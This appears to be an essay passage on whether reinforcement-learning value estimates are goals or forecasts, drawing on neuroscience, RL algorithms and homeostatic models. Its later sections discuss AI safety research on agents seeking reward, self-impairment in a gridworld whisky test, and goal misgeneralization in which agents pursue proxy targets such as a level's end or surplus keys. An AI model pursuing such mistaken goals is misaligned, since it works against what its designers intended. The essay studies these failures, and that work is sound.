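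Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief or forecast is supposed to match the world, so a mismatch is a fault in the belief or forecast. With a desire or intention, a mismatch is a reason to change the world. In Elizabeth Anscombe's classic illustration from 1957, a man goes round the shops with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both have "butter" on them and the man has bought margarine, the detective can fix his mistake by correcting his list, while the shopper can fix his only by buying butter. A setpoint is like the shopper's list, and a value estimate is like the detective's.

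The difference between a prediction and a setpoint is clearest when the return is higher than expected. Suppose a learner expects a return of 6 and gets 10. It raises its estimate and will probably repeat what it did. If the 6 were a setpoint, the learner would instead act to bring its return back down, as an air conditioner cools a room that is too warm.

Dopamine also seems to signal errors in forecasts that have nothing to do with reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another, and then that a cue predicted reward. Dopamine release tracked the prediction errors in both cases. A rat's expectation of a neutral cue doesn't seem to be a goal, which makes it easier to see its expectation of reward as another forecast. But a shared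 error signal doesn't prove that the brain uses both forecasts in the same way.

### One state with two jobs

However, a single state might have both directions of fit. A thermostat's setpoint could drift towards the reading, closing a tenth of the gap at each step while the heater closes half of it. If the setpoint starts at 20 degrees and the room at 17, they meet at 19.5. The room has warmed by 2.5 degrees and the setpoint has fallen by half a degree, so the setpoint behaves mostly like a goal and slightly like a forecast.

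In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) discuss a theory in which perception and action work together to reduce free energy, which is roughly a measure of how surprising an organism's sensory input is under its model of the world. The organism can revise its expectations to fit what it senses, or act so that it senses what it expected. The theory has no separate reward, and Friston and Ao conclude that an optimal policy corresponds to a prior expectation about how events will unfold.

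If the theory is right, some predictions are also goals, but they guide action only to the extent that they stay fixed when outcomes differ from them. An ordinary value estimate is revised instead. An ordinary learner also doesn't act to reduce its temporal-difference errors. It may choose the option with the highest estimate, but that isn't the same as acting to reduce the difference between the estimate and the return.

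In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) separated learning from choice in rats. A rat first chose between two ports, each of which usually led to a different one of two further ports. One of these further ports had an 80 per cent chance of giving water and the other a 20 per cent chance, and the chances swapped without warning. The rat had no choice at the second step, so it chose between the first pair of ports but learned about the second pair.

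The experimenters recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain where many researchers have looked for value signals. When the rat entered the second port, 36 per cent of the recorded units (single neurons or small clusters) tracked that port's value. Only 7 per cent tracked the difference in value between the two ports on offer at the first step. The experimenters then silenced the region with light. Silencing it while the rat was finding out whether it had won water made the next choice less consistent with planning, but silencing it after that and before the next choice had no detectable effect.

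The impairment left the latest outcome's influence on the next choice unchanged but reduced the influence of the two outcomes before it. Miller and colleagues got the same pattern from a computer model by weakening the old estimate's part in the learning update. The old estimate summarizes earlier trials, so weakening its part reduces their influence.

This is good evidence that a value signal can serve learning without directly driving choice. Value still plays a part in choice, because the same model computes a value for each of the first two ports and chooses by comparing them. If the second ports are worth 0.8 and 0.2, a first port that leads to the better one 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other is worth 0.32. That comparison presumably happens elsewhere in the brain.

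Someone who thinks value estimates are only forecasts can accept this. A driver, like the learner whose motorway closed, can correct a wrong prediction of her journey time and still want to arrive early. The prediction determined her route, but it was not her goal. This answer works well for the driver, who plainly has an aim besides her predictions. It is less satisfying for a simple program that has only a table of values and a rule to take the highest, because it leaves the program with no obvious goal.

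### Learning without choosing by value

Some agents don't consult values when they choose, like the policy-gradient program that learned rock-paper-scissors. A simpler case shows how such a program learns. Suppose an agent repeatedly comes to a fork where the left path gives a return of 1 and the right path gives 2. Its policy contains one adjustable number, w. When w is 0 the agent goes right half the time, and as w rises it goes right more often. After each run, the learner applies the rule

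w ← w + α × G × (the slope of log π)

Here α is the step size, G is the return from that run, and π is the probability of the action taken under the policy. The slope is how fast log π changes as w increases. With the standard formula for turning w into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ), the slope at the start is 0.5 if the agent went right and −0.5 if it went left.

With a step size of 0.1, a run to the right adds 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to w, and a run to the left subtracts 0.05. Each update makes the agent more likely to repeat the path it just took, but the update is larger for the better path. At first the agent goes each way equally often, so w rises by 0.025 per run on average. Eventually the agent nearly always goes right, without having stored a score for either path.

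A critic makes this learning steadier without indicating which path to take. Suppose it estimates the value of the fork at 1.5, the average of the two returns, and the learner subtracts that estimate from G. A run to the right now returns 0.5 more than the estimate and adds 0.025 to w. A run to the left returns 0.5 less, but its slope is negative, so it also adds 0.025. The average change is the same as before, but both runs now move w in the same direction.

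Animals may sometimes learn this way. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compares two models of how nine mice learned to collect a reward after a cue. One model learned values, and the other was a policy learner like the one in the example, a type engineers call REINFORCE. The policy learner fitted the behaviour better with the same number of free parameters.

But an agent that doesn't use value estimates to choose actions may still need them to learn. In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) point out that the G in the update is itself an estimate of an action value from a single run. The learner can't generally replace G with the immediate reward, or it would never learn to give up a small reward now for a larger one later. The replacement works only in tasks where choices have no later consequences. Fox and Loewenstein suspect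 that the popularity of these tasks in laboratory work has made policy-gradient methods look more independent of value than they are.

Fox and Loewenstein call the policy learner's values "volatile" because it discards them after each run and can't look them up when it acts. In a value-based learner the policy is volatile, because the learner computes it from stored values each time it acts. Neither design is simpler in every respect. A value-based model may need extra parameters to turn values into choices, but a REINFORCE learner has to store whole runs, while a temporal-difference learner can update after every step. Some policy-gradient methods avoid computing values directly by keeping a running trace of the states and actions visited, though Fox and Loewenstein note that one could still derive values from that trace mathematically.

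They trace the need for value to the standard assumption that the agent maximises its expected discounted return. Value is defined as this expected return, so any method that pursues this objective has to estimate value somehow. Avoiding value would require a different objective. The classical value function also depends on assumptions that may not hold in animals, such as indifference to risk and a constant rate of discounting. A policy-gradient method can work without some of these assumptions if the agent can judge how successful a whole run was.

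This supports the forecast view by confirming that value can be confined to learning. But if the objective is high value, then high value starts to look like the goal. The best response is that expected return is the objective theorists use to derive the rule for changing w, and the standard by which that rule improves the policy. The policy at the fork is only a probability of turning right and does not represent that standard.

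### Do brains choose by value?

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains normally choose by comparing scores for the options. They propose that direct policy learning can explain much of what looks like valuation in people and animals. By "value" they mean the worth of a single item, such as a sip of juice. This corresponds to reward, not to the expected return that a critic estimates, so their argument does not rule out a critic in the brain.

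They illustrate the alternative with an actor–critic learner whose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. By the end of training, the actor's tendencies to choose these actions might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It behaves optimally, but its tendencies no longer rank the fourth action equal to the third, or the second above the first.

In one experiment they cite, people made a mistake that a policy learner would make. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to choose the less punishing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair, even though the less rewarding option was worth more. This counts against the idea that the brain gives each option a fixed score, but a brain that scored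 each option relative to its usual alternative would make the same mistake.

Neurons whose activity varies with value might instead be signalling attention, or which juice is on offer. Hayden and Niv suggest checking this by testing whether two cues that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice, shown together for the first time, produce the same activity as one cue that promises 0.2 millilitres. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had run this test.

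The strongest reply comes from experiments that change the neurons' activity instead of only recording it. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* cites evidence that some neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex encode an offer's value the same way regardless of the alternative, and that electrical stimulation there alters choices. In one experiment, monkeys chose between varying amounts of two juices, and a weak current shifted their choices towards the juice whose value varied more widely in that session. Value coding explains this well, because the neurons adapt their firing to the range of values on offer, so a few extra spikes represent a larger increase in value when the range is wide. It is hard to see why the range would matter if the neurons only identified the juices.

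Later stimulation experiments by Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, also implicate the region in comparing offers. The results in rats are less consistent. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) silenced part of the region without changing how rats chose between goods, though the same silencing disrupted another task. They had earlier found no effect on choice from silencing a neighbouring part. The discrepancy may come from differences between species or tasks, and Miller and colleagues suggest that the region might update an animal's strategy at different moments in different tasks.

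The monkey experiments count strongly against the claim that brains don't choose by value, but less strongly against the claim that value estimates are only forecasts, since a monkey could choose by comparing two forecasts of how good the juice will be.

### What training leaves behind

In a 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner made the related argument that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent tries to get. Reward changes the agent's policy during training, and what the agent seeks afterwards depends on the resulting policy. In Turner's sense, an agent seeks reward only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

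Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button, because its training has strengthened computations about rubbish, not about the button. A robot that cared about tidying might even avoid the button, since pressing it could make the robot care about something else.

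Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because selection favours everything that goes along with reward. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, but people want many other things.

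There are also theorems that some learners converge on the policy with the highest return if they keep trying every action. Turner thinks a capable agent in the real world would not do this, just as people can avoid becoming addicted to a drug by never trying it.

In a note added in 2023, Turner restricted the essay's claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without learning a model of the world. Turner expects similar conclusions to hold for some agents that do have a model, but not for an idealised agent that plans explicitly to maximise its reward signal. Turner suspects that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation is search at run time. In 2025 Turner also conceded that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they could have thoughts about reward early on. Training could then strengthen those thoughts,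 though experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

Much of the argument about reward also applies to value estimates. In a policy-gradient method with a critic, the estimates affect the policy as reward does, by changing how much each action is strengthened. An estimate can shape a policy without the policy representing it, let alone trying to make it high. At the fork, there was even less reason to think that the critic determined what the agent came to seek than to think that reward did, since subtracting the critic's estimate left the average change in w the same.

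The critic has more influence when the learner uses the critic's estimate of the next state in place of the rewards still to come. Suppose the critic rates a room at 3 when the room is worth 1. Entering the room will then count as a success, and the policy will shift towards entering it until the critic's estimate is corrected. Even so, the critic shapes the policy without necessarily being its goal.

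The argument doesn't apply to an agent that looks up its value estimates whenever it acts, like the tic-tac-toe program, because the estimates are part of the decision. For such an agent, the forecast view has to rely on direction of fit.

### Where the goal would be instead

If the goal isn't in the critic, it might be in the policy's dispositions. A robot that gets rubbish into bins from many starting points, and finds another way when something blocks its path, could have tidying as its goal even if no single part of it represents a tidy room. This is close to the behavioural account of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow.

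But many dispositions are just habits. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. In one part of the striatum, dopamine tracked how unexpected the mouse's own movement was, given the sound. The signal shrank as the mice learned, grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, and didn't respond to changes in the size of the reward. Stimulating dopamine release there as a mouse moved made the mouse more likely to repeat that movement. Mice can't learn which action is rewarded from this signal without help from ordinary reward prediction errors, but the signal can strengthen an action simply because the mouse keeps doing it. To treat dispositions as goals, one would have to exclude those that persist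 when they no longer achieve anything.

Another possibility is that the goal is a separate state from which the agent works out its values. *Taking stock of value in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Knudsen and Wallis, 2022) reviews the theory that this brain region helps to represent a map of how situations lead to one another. In its example, a diner plans to order dessert but, after talking to a health-conscious friend, decides to skip it and get the bill. She doesn't have to relearn how restaurants work, because she can use the same map to reach a different goal.

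A planner in a row of five rooms works similarly. If its target is room 5, with a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.9, then rooms 2, 3 and 4 are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If its target changes to room 1, they are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The values follow from the target and the map, so the target is the better candidate for the goal. The target also has the right direction of fit, since the planner moves to the target rather than moving the target to its own location. In people, though, a change of target needs an explanation, and the diner seems to have changed hers because she came to think less of dessert.

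Some agents may have no goal. After enough training, the policy at the fork consists of one large number that makes it turn right. It has no representation of what lies to the right, and if somebody swapped the two returns and stopped the training, it would keep turning right. Whoever arranged the returns had a goal, but we gain little by attributing one to the policy. This is harder to say of the tidying robot, which can reach the same result in ways nobody taught it.

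## Whether a goal can depend on the current policy

Someone who sprains an ankle on the way to the station walks more slowly, but the station is still her goal. A setpoint also stays the same when the controller gets worse. The proportional controller with a setpoint of 20 and a gain of 0.5 let a cold room settle at 18. If a fault halved the gain, the room would settle at 16, but the setpoint would still be 20. A value estimate is a forecast of the return under a particular policy, so it has to fall when the agent gets worse at its task. If goals stay the same when abilities change, value estimates don't seem to be goals.

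### The corridor and the ledge

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of five squares. It gets a reward of 1 for leaving by the right end and nothing for leaving by the left, and the discount is 0.9. If the agent always moves right, it leaves on its third step from the middle square, so the middle square is worth 0.9² = 0.81.

Now suppose the agent moves left or right at random. Each square is then worth 0.45 times the sum of its neighbours' values, and the last square gets an extra 0.5 for the even chance of leaving with the reward. Solving the five equations gives 0.07, 0.15, 0.26, 0.43 and 0.69 from left to right. The middle square is worth about 0.26, less than a third of its earlier value, although the corridor and the reward are the same. Sutton and Barto use this random walk without a discount, which makes the middle square worth 0.5, the chance of leaving by the right. Discounting lowers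 this to about 0.26 because the walk takes many steps.

The change does no harm here, because the values rise to the right under both policies. An agent that moved to the best-rated neighbouring square would move right with either set of values. Policy iteration, a standard method that Vernade and colleagues describe, evaluates a policy, switches to the actions that look best by those values, and then evaluates the new policy. One round turns the random walker into an agent that always moves right, and the next evaluation replaces 0.26 with 0.81.

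In other cases the ranking changes. Suppose that a ledge is one step from a reward of 1, but the agent falls with probability e, and falling gives a reward of −10. The ledge is worth (1 − e) − 10e = 1 − 11e. A safe path reaches the same reward in five steps, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656. An agent that falls one time in a hundred should take the ledge, which is worth 0.89. An agent that falls five times in a hundred should take the path, because the ledge is worth only 0.45. The order reverses when e is about 0.03. Both agents prefer the reward to falling and prefer to get it sooner, but they rank the two routes differently.

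### What Sarsa and Q-learning learn

Sutton and Barto ran an experiment of this kind with two learning methods. An agent has to cross a grid from a start square to a goal square, with a cliff between them. Each step gives a reward of -1, and stepping off the cliff gives -100 and sends the agent back to the start. During learning, the agent takes a random action a tenth of the time.

Both methods apply temporal-difference learning to action values, and they differ in one term. For the next state, Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes there, including the random ones. Q-learning uses the value of the best-rated action, whether or not the agent takes it:

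Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning learned the values of the best policy, which goes along the edge of the cliff. Sarsa learned to take a longer route, well away from the edge. The Q-learning agent sometimes fell because it kept making random moves, so it collected less reward during learning than the Sarsa agent did.

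One action in ten is random, and a quarter of random actions beside the cliff lead over it, so each step along the edge has a 2.5 per cent chance of ending in a fall. These falls lower the expected reward by about 2.5 per step, while the detour lowers it by only 1 for each of a few extra steps. Sarsa's values include these falls. In Q-learning, a fall lowers the value of stepping towards the cliff but not the value of walking beside it, because Q-learning computes that value from the best next action, which is never to step off. If the random moves gradually stop, both methods end up with the route along the edge, and Sarsa's agent changes its preferred route only because its own actions have become less random.

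*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a test in which the agent can make itself worse at the task. A gold coin is worth 50 and ends the run. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5, but after drinking it the agent acts at random 90 per cent of the time. With the test's discount of 0.99, reaching the coin a dozen steps later reduces the return by more than the whisky adds. A deep Q-learning agent drank the whisky, because Q-learning calculates values as if a drunk agent would still walk straight to the gold. The same agent with Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid the whisky.

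A value estimate reflects an agent's faults only if the learning rule includes their effects in the calculation. On-policy methods evaluate the policy that the agent follows, and off-policy methods can evaluate another one, but even an on-policy method can leave the faults out. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) considers agents whose chosen actions may differ from the ones they carry out, as can happen after damage. One version of Sarsa updates with the action that the agent carries out, and another updates with an action drawn from the intended policy. The second version is still on-policy, but it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which ignores the damage and so gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

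### What the critic never sees

A value estimate can also stay the same when the reward changes. Suppose leaving the corridor by the left brings 100 instead of nothing. Under the policy of always moving right, the five squares are still worth 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, since that policy never leaves by the left. A perfect critic would give the same five values for both reward functions. But an agent seeking the most reward would now turn round, because going left from the middle is worth 81.

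Action values contain more information. A complete table has an entry for going left from the first square, which would be 0 under one reward function and 100 under the other. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that a policy's exact action values determine the average reward for every action in every state, given the policy and how the environment responds. But this agent never goes left, so it can get that entry right only by generalising correctly from other actions. An observer who sees only an optimal agent's runs learns even less, because the rewards in places the agent never visits could be almost anything, as long as the penalties for getting there outweigh any gain.

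Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a real critic with this problem. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so a reward for reaching the coin could not be distinguished from a reward for reaching the end. They compared the critic's value estimates for images with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference.

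Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. If such levels are too rare, they have little effect on ordinary training. For example, if the coin is elsewhere in one level in a thousand, ignoring it might lower the return by 10 in that level but by only 0.01 on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their largest expected shortfall instead of maximizing their average return, which would give that level far more weight. In experiments, this made agents less likely to pursue the wrong goal but did not always prevent it.

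### From policy dependence to "not a goal"

The argument against treating value estimates as an agent's goal is that they change when the agent gets better or worse at pursuing its goal, at least once they are accurate. The goal does not change merely for that reason, so the value estimates are not the goal.

Language model training illustrates the second premise. In one common arrangement, a reward model scores each finished answer, and a critic predicts that score while the answer is incomplete. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, the reward model stays fixed so that the objective doesn't change, while the critic keeps learning because it estimates the return under the current policy.

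Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, asked GPT-5 to estimate the chance that a much weaker model would correctly finish a partly written mathematics solution. GPT-5's typical error was about 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fell to about 0.36 when it was given extra information about the weaker model, including its size and average success rate. A small critic trained on the weaker model's actual results had an error of 0.23. Language models are often good at judging finished answers, but the value of a partly written one depends on which model will finish it.

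Someone who thinks the critic holds the goal could accept the facts in both premises and say that the goal changes too. On this view, the agent on the ledge gets a different goal when it becomes unsteady. But then it is hard to say that training makes an agent better at pursuing its goal, since every improvement in the policy would also replace the goal. The rise from 0.26 to 0.81 in the corridor counts as progress because the reward for leaving by the right stays the same.

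A value estimate also adjusts when the agent fails, which is a problem if the estimate is meant to be a goal. When the thermostat's gain halves, its control error grows from 2 degrees to 4. But if a fault made the agent in the corridor wander at random, its critic would eventually lower its value estimate for the middle square to 0.26, and the temporal-difference errors would then average zero.

### Aims that change with abilities

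The first premise does not always hold for people. A runner who hoped to finish a marathon in three hours may injure her knee and aim for four hours instead. Setpoints can change for similar reasons, as when a factory's optimiser lowers a target temperature because a heater has failed.

But the runner could have kept her old aim. That might be foolish, and she would probably miss it, but three hours would still be her goal. A critic that kept the middle square at 0.81 while the agent wandered at random would be wrong. The premise should therefore be that a goal can stay the same when the agent's abilities change, even if it often doesn't. An accurate estimate of the return under the current policy generally can't stay the same, so the argument still holds with the corrected premise.

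A better reply is that some values do not depend on the current policy. The optimal value of a state is the expected return from that state under the best possible policy. The middle of the corridor has an optimal value of 0.81 even while the agent is moving at random, and the agent can learn that value from random moves using Q-learning, provided it keeps trying every action in every state.

Optimal values still depend on the dynamics, or how the environment responds to actions. If the floor is slippery and every step goes the wrong way a fifth of the time, the best policy is still to try to move right, but the middle square is worth only 0.68. In Sutton and Barto's golf example, the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still needed. The tee is worth −6 with only a putter. Adding a driver raises its value to −3, because two drives and a putt are enough, even though the hole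 is in the same place.

This matters because many changes in ability are changes in the dynamics. A sprained ankle changes what happens when the walker takes a step more than it changes which steps she tries to take. Optimal values don't depend on how well the agent currently chooses, but they do depend on how well its body carries out the choices. If the agent falls from the ledge because its legs are weak, rather than because it chooses random actions, even the optimal values will reverse at an e of about 0.03.

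It is also unclear whether animals learn optimal values. Suppose an animal sees two options worth 0.8 and 0.2 and is about to take the worse one by mistake. Sarsa would base its prediction error on the 0.2 and Q-learning on the 0.8, as Bellot, Khamassi and colleagues (2013) explain in *Which Temporal Difference learning algorithm best reproduces dopamine activity*. They noted that recordings of dopamine neurons had led to contradictory interpretations. More recently, *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reported that signals recorded after a change of rules clearly favoured Sarsa, but described the wider evidence as mixed. The review *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* concludes that dopamine responses during decisions reflect the value of the chosen option, which also fits Sarsa better.

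One could instead make the policy an input to the value estimate. *V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimator that takes a language model's record of successes and failures and predicts whether that model will answer a new question correctly. The estimator's parameters stay fixed while the language model trains, although its output changes. In tests on three models, it predicted success better than an ordinary critic that had to keep learning. But it can rate any model, and one use is to send each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it. It would be odd to say that it contains the goals of all the models it rates, so a value estimate made independent of any particular policy in this way looks more like a forecast than a goal.

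### Means and ends

Another reply, suggested by the ledge example, is that an agent's final goal may stay fixed while its instrumental goals, the ones it pursues for the sake of something else, vary with its abilities. Dependence on the current policy is a fault in a final goal but useful in an instrumental one. For example, two walkers may both want to cross a river, but the steady one heads for the stepping stones and the unsteady one for the bridge.

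Langosco and colleagues also show what can happen when an instrumental goal does not adjust. They trained an agent in mazes where it needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening a chest. There were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. They then tested it with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. Under accurate values for the new mazes, the spare keys would have been worth nothing.

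This reply answers the objection only by conceding that the final goal is something other than the value estimate. It also makes the ledge or the bridge the instrumental goal, not the estimate attached to it. The estimate helps the agent choose which means to pursue, and it can do that well only if it depends on the agent's abilities.

### What stays the same

If the final goal doesn't depend on the policy, it might be the reward function. The reward for leaving the corridor at the right end is 1 for both a random walker and an agent that never makes a wrong move.

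But very different reward functions can serve the same purpose, like the two ways of writing the leaky room's costs. Potential shaping, a general form of that rewriting, gives every state s a number Φ(s), with 0 for the end of the run, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the corridor, let Φ be the optimal value of each square. Every step to the right now has a reward of 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = 0, and so does leaving by the right, since 1 − 1 = 0. A step left from the middle has a reward of 0.9 × 0.73 − 0.81, or about −0.15. The new reward function gives the agent nothing for getting out and a negative reward for going the wrong way. From any given square, the shaping lowers the return of every completed run by the same amount, so the best policy hasn't changed. If the reward function is the goal, these are two different goals, but they seem to be the same one.

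An ordering of outcomes avoids this problem. Complete runs from the same starting square have the same order before and after shaping, and doubling all the rewards doesn't change it. But an ordering isn't enough to choose an action when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the reward for falling from the ledge is −2 instead of −10. The agent still prefers an early reward to a late one, and a late one to a fall, but the ledge is now worth 1 − 3e. An agent that slips 5% of the time should now take the ledge, which is worth 0.85, instead of the path.

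The ordering therefore has to cover gambles, such as a 95 per cent chance of the reward and a 5 per cent chance of a fall. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between gambles over whole runs determine the reward function for everything the agent could reach, apart from its scale and shaping that gives all starting states the same Φ. This ordering looks like the best general candidate for a stable goal. It captures how bad a fall is compared with the reward, which affects what the agent should do, and ignores differences that don't affect it.

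A target is simpler and often sufficient. In the control problems that Vernade and colleagues describe, it comes before any policy. But a target of reaching the reward does not determine how much risk to take on the ledge, and a robot that has to run as fast as possible has no target speed.

Action values are a poor substitute for any of these when the world changes. Suppose an agent falls from the ledge one time in ten. If the reward for crossing is 1 and the penalty for falling is 10, taking the ledge is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. It would also be worth −0.1 if the reward were 0 and the penalty were 1. If a railing then prevented all falls, the ledge would be worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. An agent that had stored only the −0.1 could not tell which new value was correct and would have to learn it from experience, whereas an agent that had stored the reward for crossing and the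 penalty for falling could calculate it immediately.

Some value tables contain a part that doesn't depend on the policy. In the tic-tac-toe program's table, the entries for finished games stay the same however the program plays, because no moves are left. These entries specify which outcomes the program should bring about or avoid, while the entries for unfinished games depend on how it plays. A running robot's task has no finished positions, so its value function has no such fixed entries.

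## Whether a goal needs a point at which it is met

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has nothing left to correct when the room reaches that temperature, and if the room gets warmer, the control error changes sign. Scores rarely have such a point. Even an ordering that includes gambles ranks outcomes without marking any of them as enough. If a goal has to be something an agent can meet, even a stable score might not be a goal.

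### Getting richer

Many ordinary aims have a condition of success. Someone looking for her keys succeeds when she finds them, and then stops looking. If nothing would count as finding them, it would be hard to say what she was trying to do. Rosenblueth and colleagues used a final condition to distinguish the homing torpedo from the clock, but a value estimate of 0.8 doesn't seem to provide one.

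Some people want to get richer, and no bank balance would satisfy them. Their aim still explains which jobs they take, and they can pursue it well or badly. If they could earn either 100 dollars or 10,000 for the same work, they would take the 10,000. That conflicts with the reply that their aim does have a condition of success, being richer than before, which they meet and then renew. Such an aim would work like a setpoint that always stayed a dollar ahead of their balance, and somebody with that setpoint would take the 100, because the 10,000 overshoots by more.

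Another reply is that an investor wants to be as rich as possible, which is achievable in principle. But investors couldn't tell from their balance whether they had achieved it, because that depends on every opportunity they passed up. It seems simpler to accept that success can come in degrees. An investor whose money doubles has done better than one whose money grows by a tenth, even if neither has finished.

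Work toward a goal can continue after the goal is met. A search for keys ends when they are found, but a thermostat has to keep the room at 20 degrees all winter. Some scores also have a limit, such as the 1 that a tic-tac-toe program assigns to a win. A setpoint is distinctive because the controller also resists going past it. If the sun warms the room to 23, a controller with a cooler brings it back to 20, an agent whose goal is at least 20 degrees leaves it alone, and an agent that scores warmth without limit tries to make the room warmer.

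### Reward as a fall in need

Hunger seems to have a point at which it is met, since animals stop eating when they have had enough. Yet animals also learn where to find food by trial and error, as reinforcement learners do. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined the two by defining reward in terms of setpoints. Their model treats the body as a list of quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with its own setpoint. The drive, D, is the distance between the body's present state, H, and its setpoints. If an outcome such as a meal changes the state by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

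r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an animal has one quantity with a setpoint of 10, its drive is the distance from 10, and a dose of food adds 2. At level 4, a dose reduces the drive from 6 to 4, so the reward is 2. At level 9, a dose moves the animal from 1 below the setpoint to 1 above, so the drive stays at 1 and the reward is 0. At level 10, a dose raises the drive from 0 to 2, so the reward is −2.

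The animal can learn from these rewards by temporal-difference learning or another standard method. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if it discounts the future, the policy with the highest return is also the one that keeps the discounted sum of its deviations lowest. Adding up the rewards step by step shows why:

return = D(H₀) − (1 − γ)[D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + …]

The animal can't change its present drive, D(H₀), so it can raise the return only by reducing the later drives in the bracket. Without discounting, 1 − γ is zero and the bracket drops out. The rewards then add up to the first drive minus the last, whatever happens in between. An animal at its setpoint could starve itself down to level 4 and eat its way back for a net reward of zero, since it would lose 6 and then gain 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would lose 6 now, and the 6 it gained a step later would count as only 5.4.

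This model shows that an agent can maximise a score and still have a goal that it can meet, because at the setpoint the drive is zero and no further reward is available. The model also separates the goal from the value estimate. An animal at level 4 that can eat enough to return to 10 at once has a value of 6, while a well-fed animal that can stay at 10 has a value of 0. Value is highest when the animal is hungriest, as long as it can eat, even though its goal is to be well fed.

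### What the model explains

Plain distance makes a dose worth as much at level 8 as at level 4, but animals work harder for food when they are hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a curved drive:

D(H) = (Σ|h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m), with n > m > 1

Here h is the level of each quantity and h* is its setpoint. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of the shortfall. If the setpoint is 10, a dose of 2 is worth 36 − 16 = 20 at level 4, but only 4 at level 8.

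The same curve produces aversion to risk. At level 4, a guaranteed dose of 2 is worth 20, while an even chance of a dose of 4 is worth 16, half of 32. One need can also suppress another. If an animal is 2 short of food and has enough water, a dose of food is worth 4. If it is also 6 short of water, the same dose is worth about 0.2.

The model also accounts for corrections that come before any error. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals were given the same signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A loop that responds only to its present error would not produce this rise, because there is no error yet when the signal comes. In the simulation, an agent learns to start warming itself at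 the signal because doing so keeps its temperature closer to the setpoint later.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, add that such a learner may move away from a setpoint on purpose. During an infection, a higher temperature can help the immune system recover, so a fever may reduce the total error over time. Their review also presents the theory as an unusual control problem, in which the quantity to be minimized depends only on the inside of the body, but the animal acts mostly on the outside world, for example by walking to food. A simple feedback loop that senses low blood sugar cannot work out the route to the food.

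Other theories multiply the size of a meal by the animal's need, and they differ from Keramati and Gutkin's rule when the meal is bigger than the animal needs. For an animal 1 short of its setpoint, a meal of 5 would be worth 5 on the multiplying rule. It would be worth 1 − 4 = −3 on the plain-distance version of Keramati and Gutkin's rule, because the animal would go from 1 below the setpoint to 4 above it. Their model predicts that reward rises with the size of a meal and then falls. Observing this pattern would be direct evidence that the animal treats the setpoint as a target and not as a minimum.

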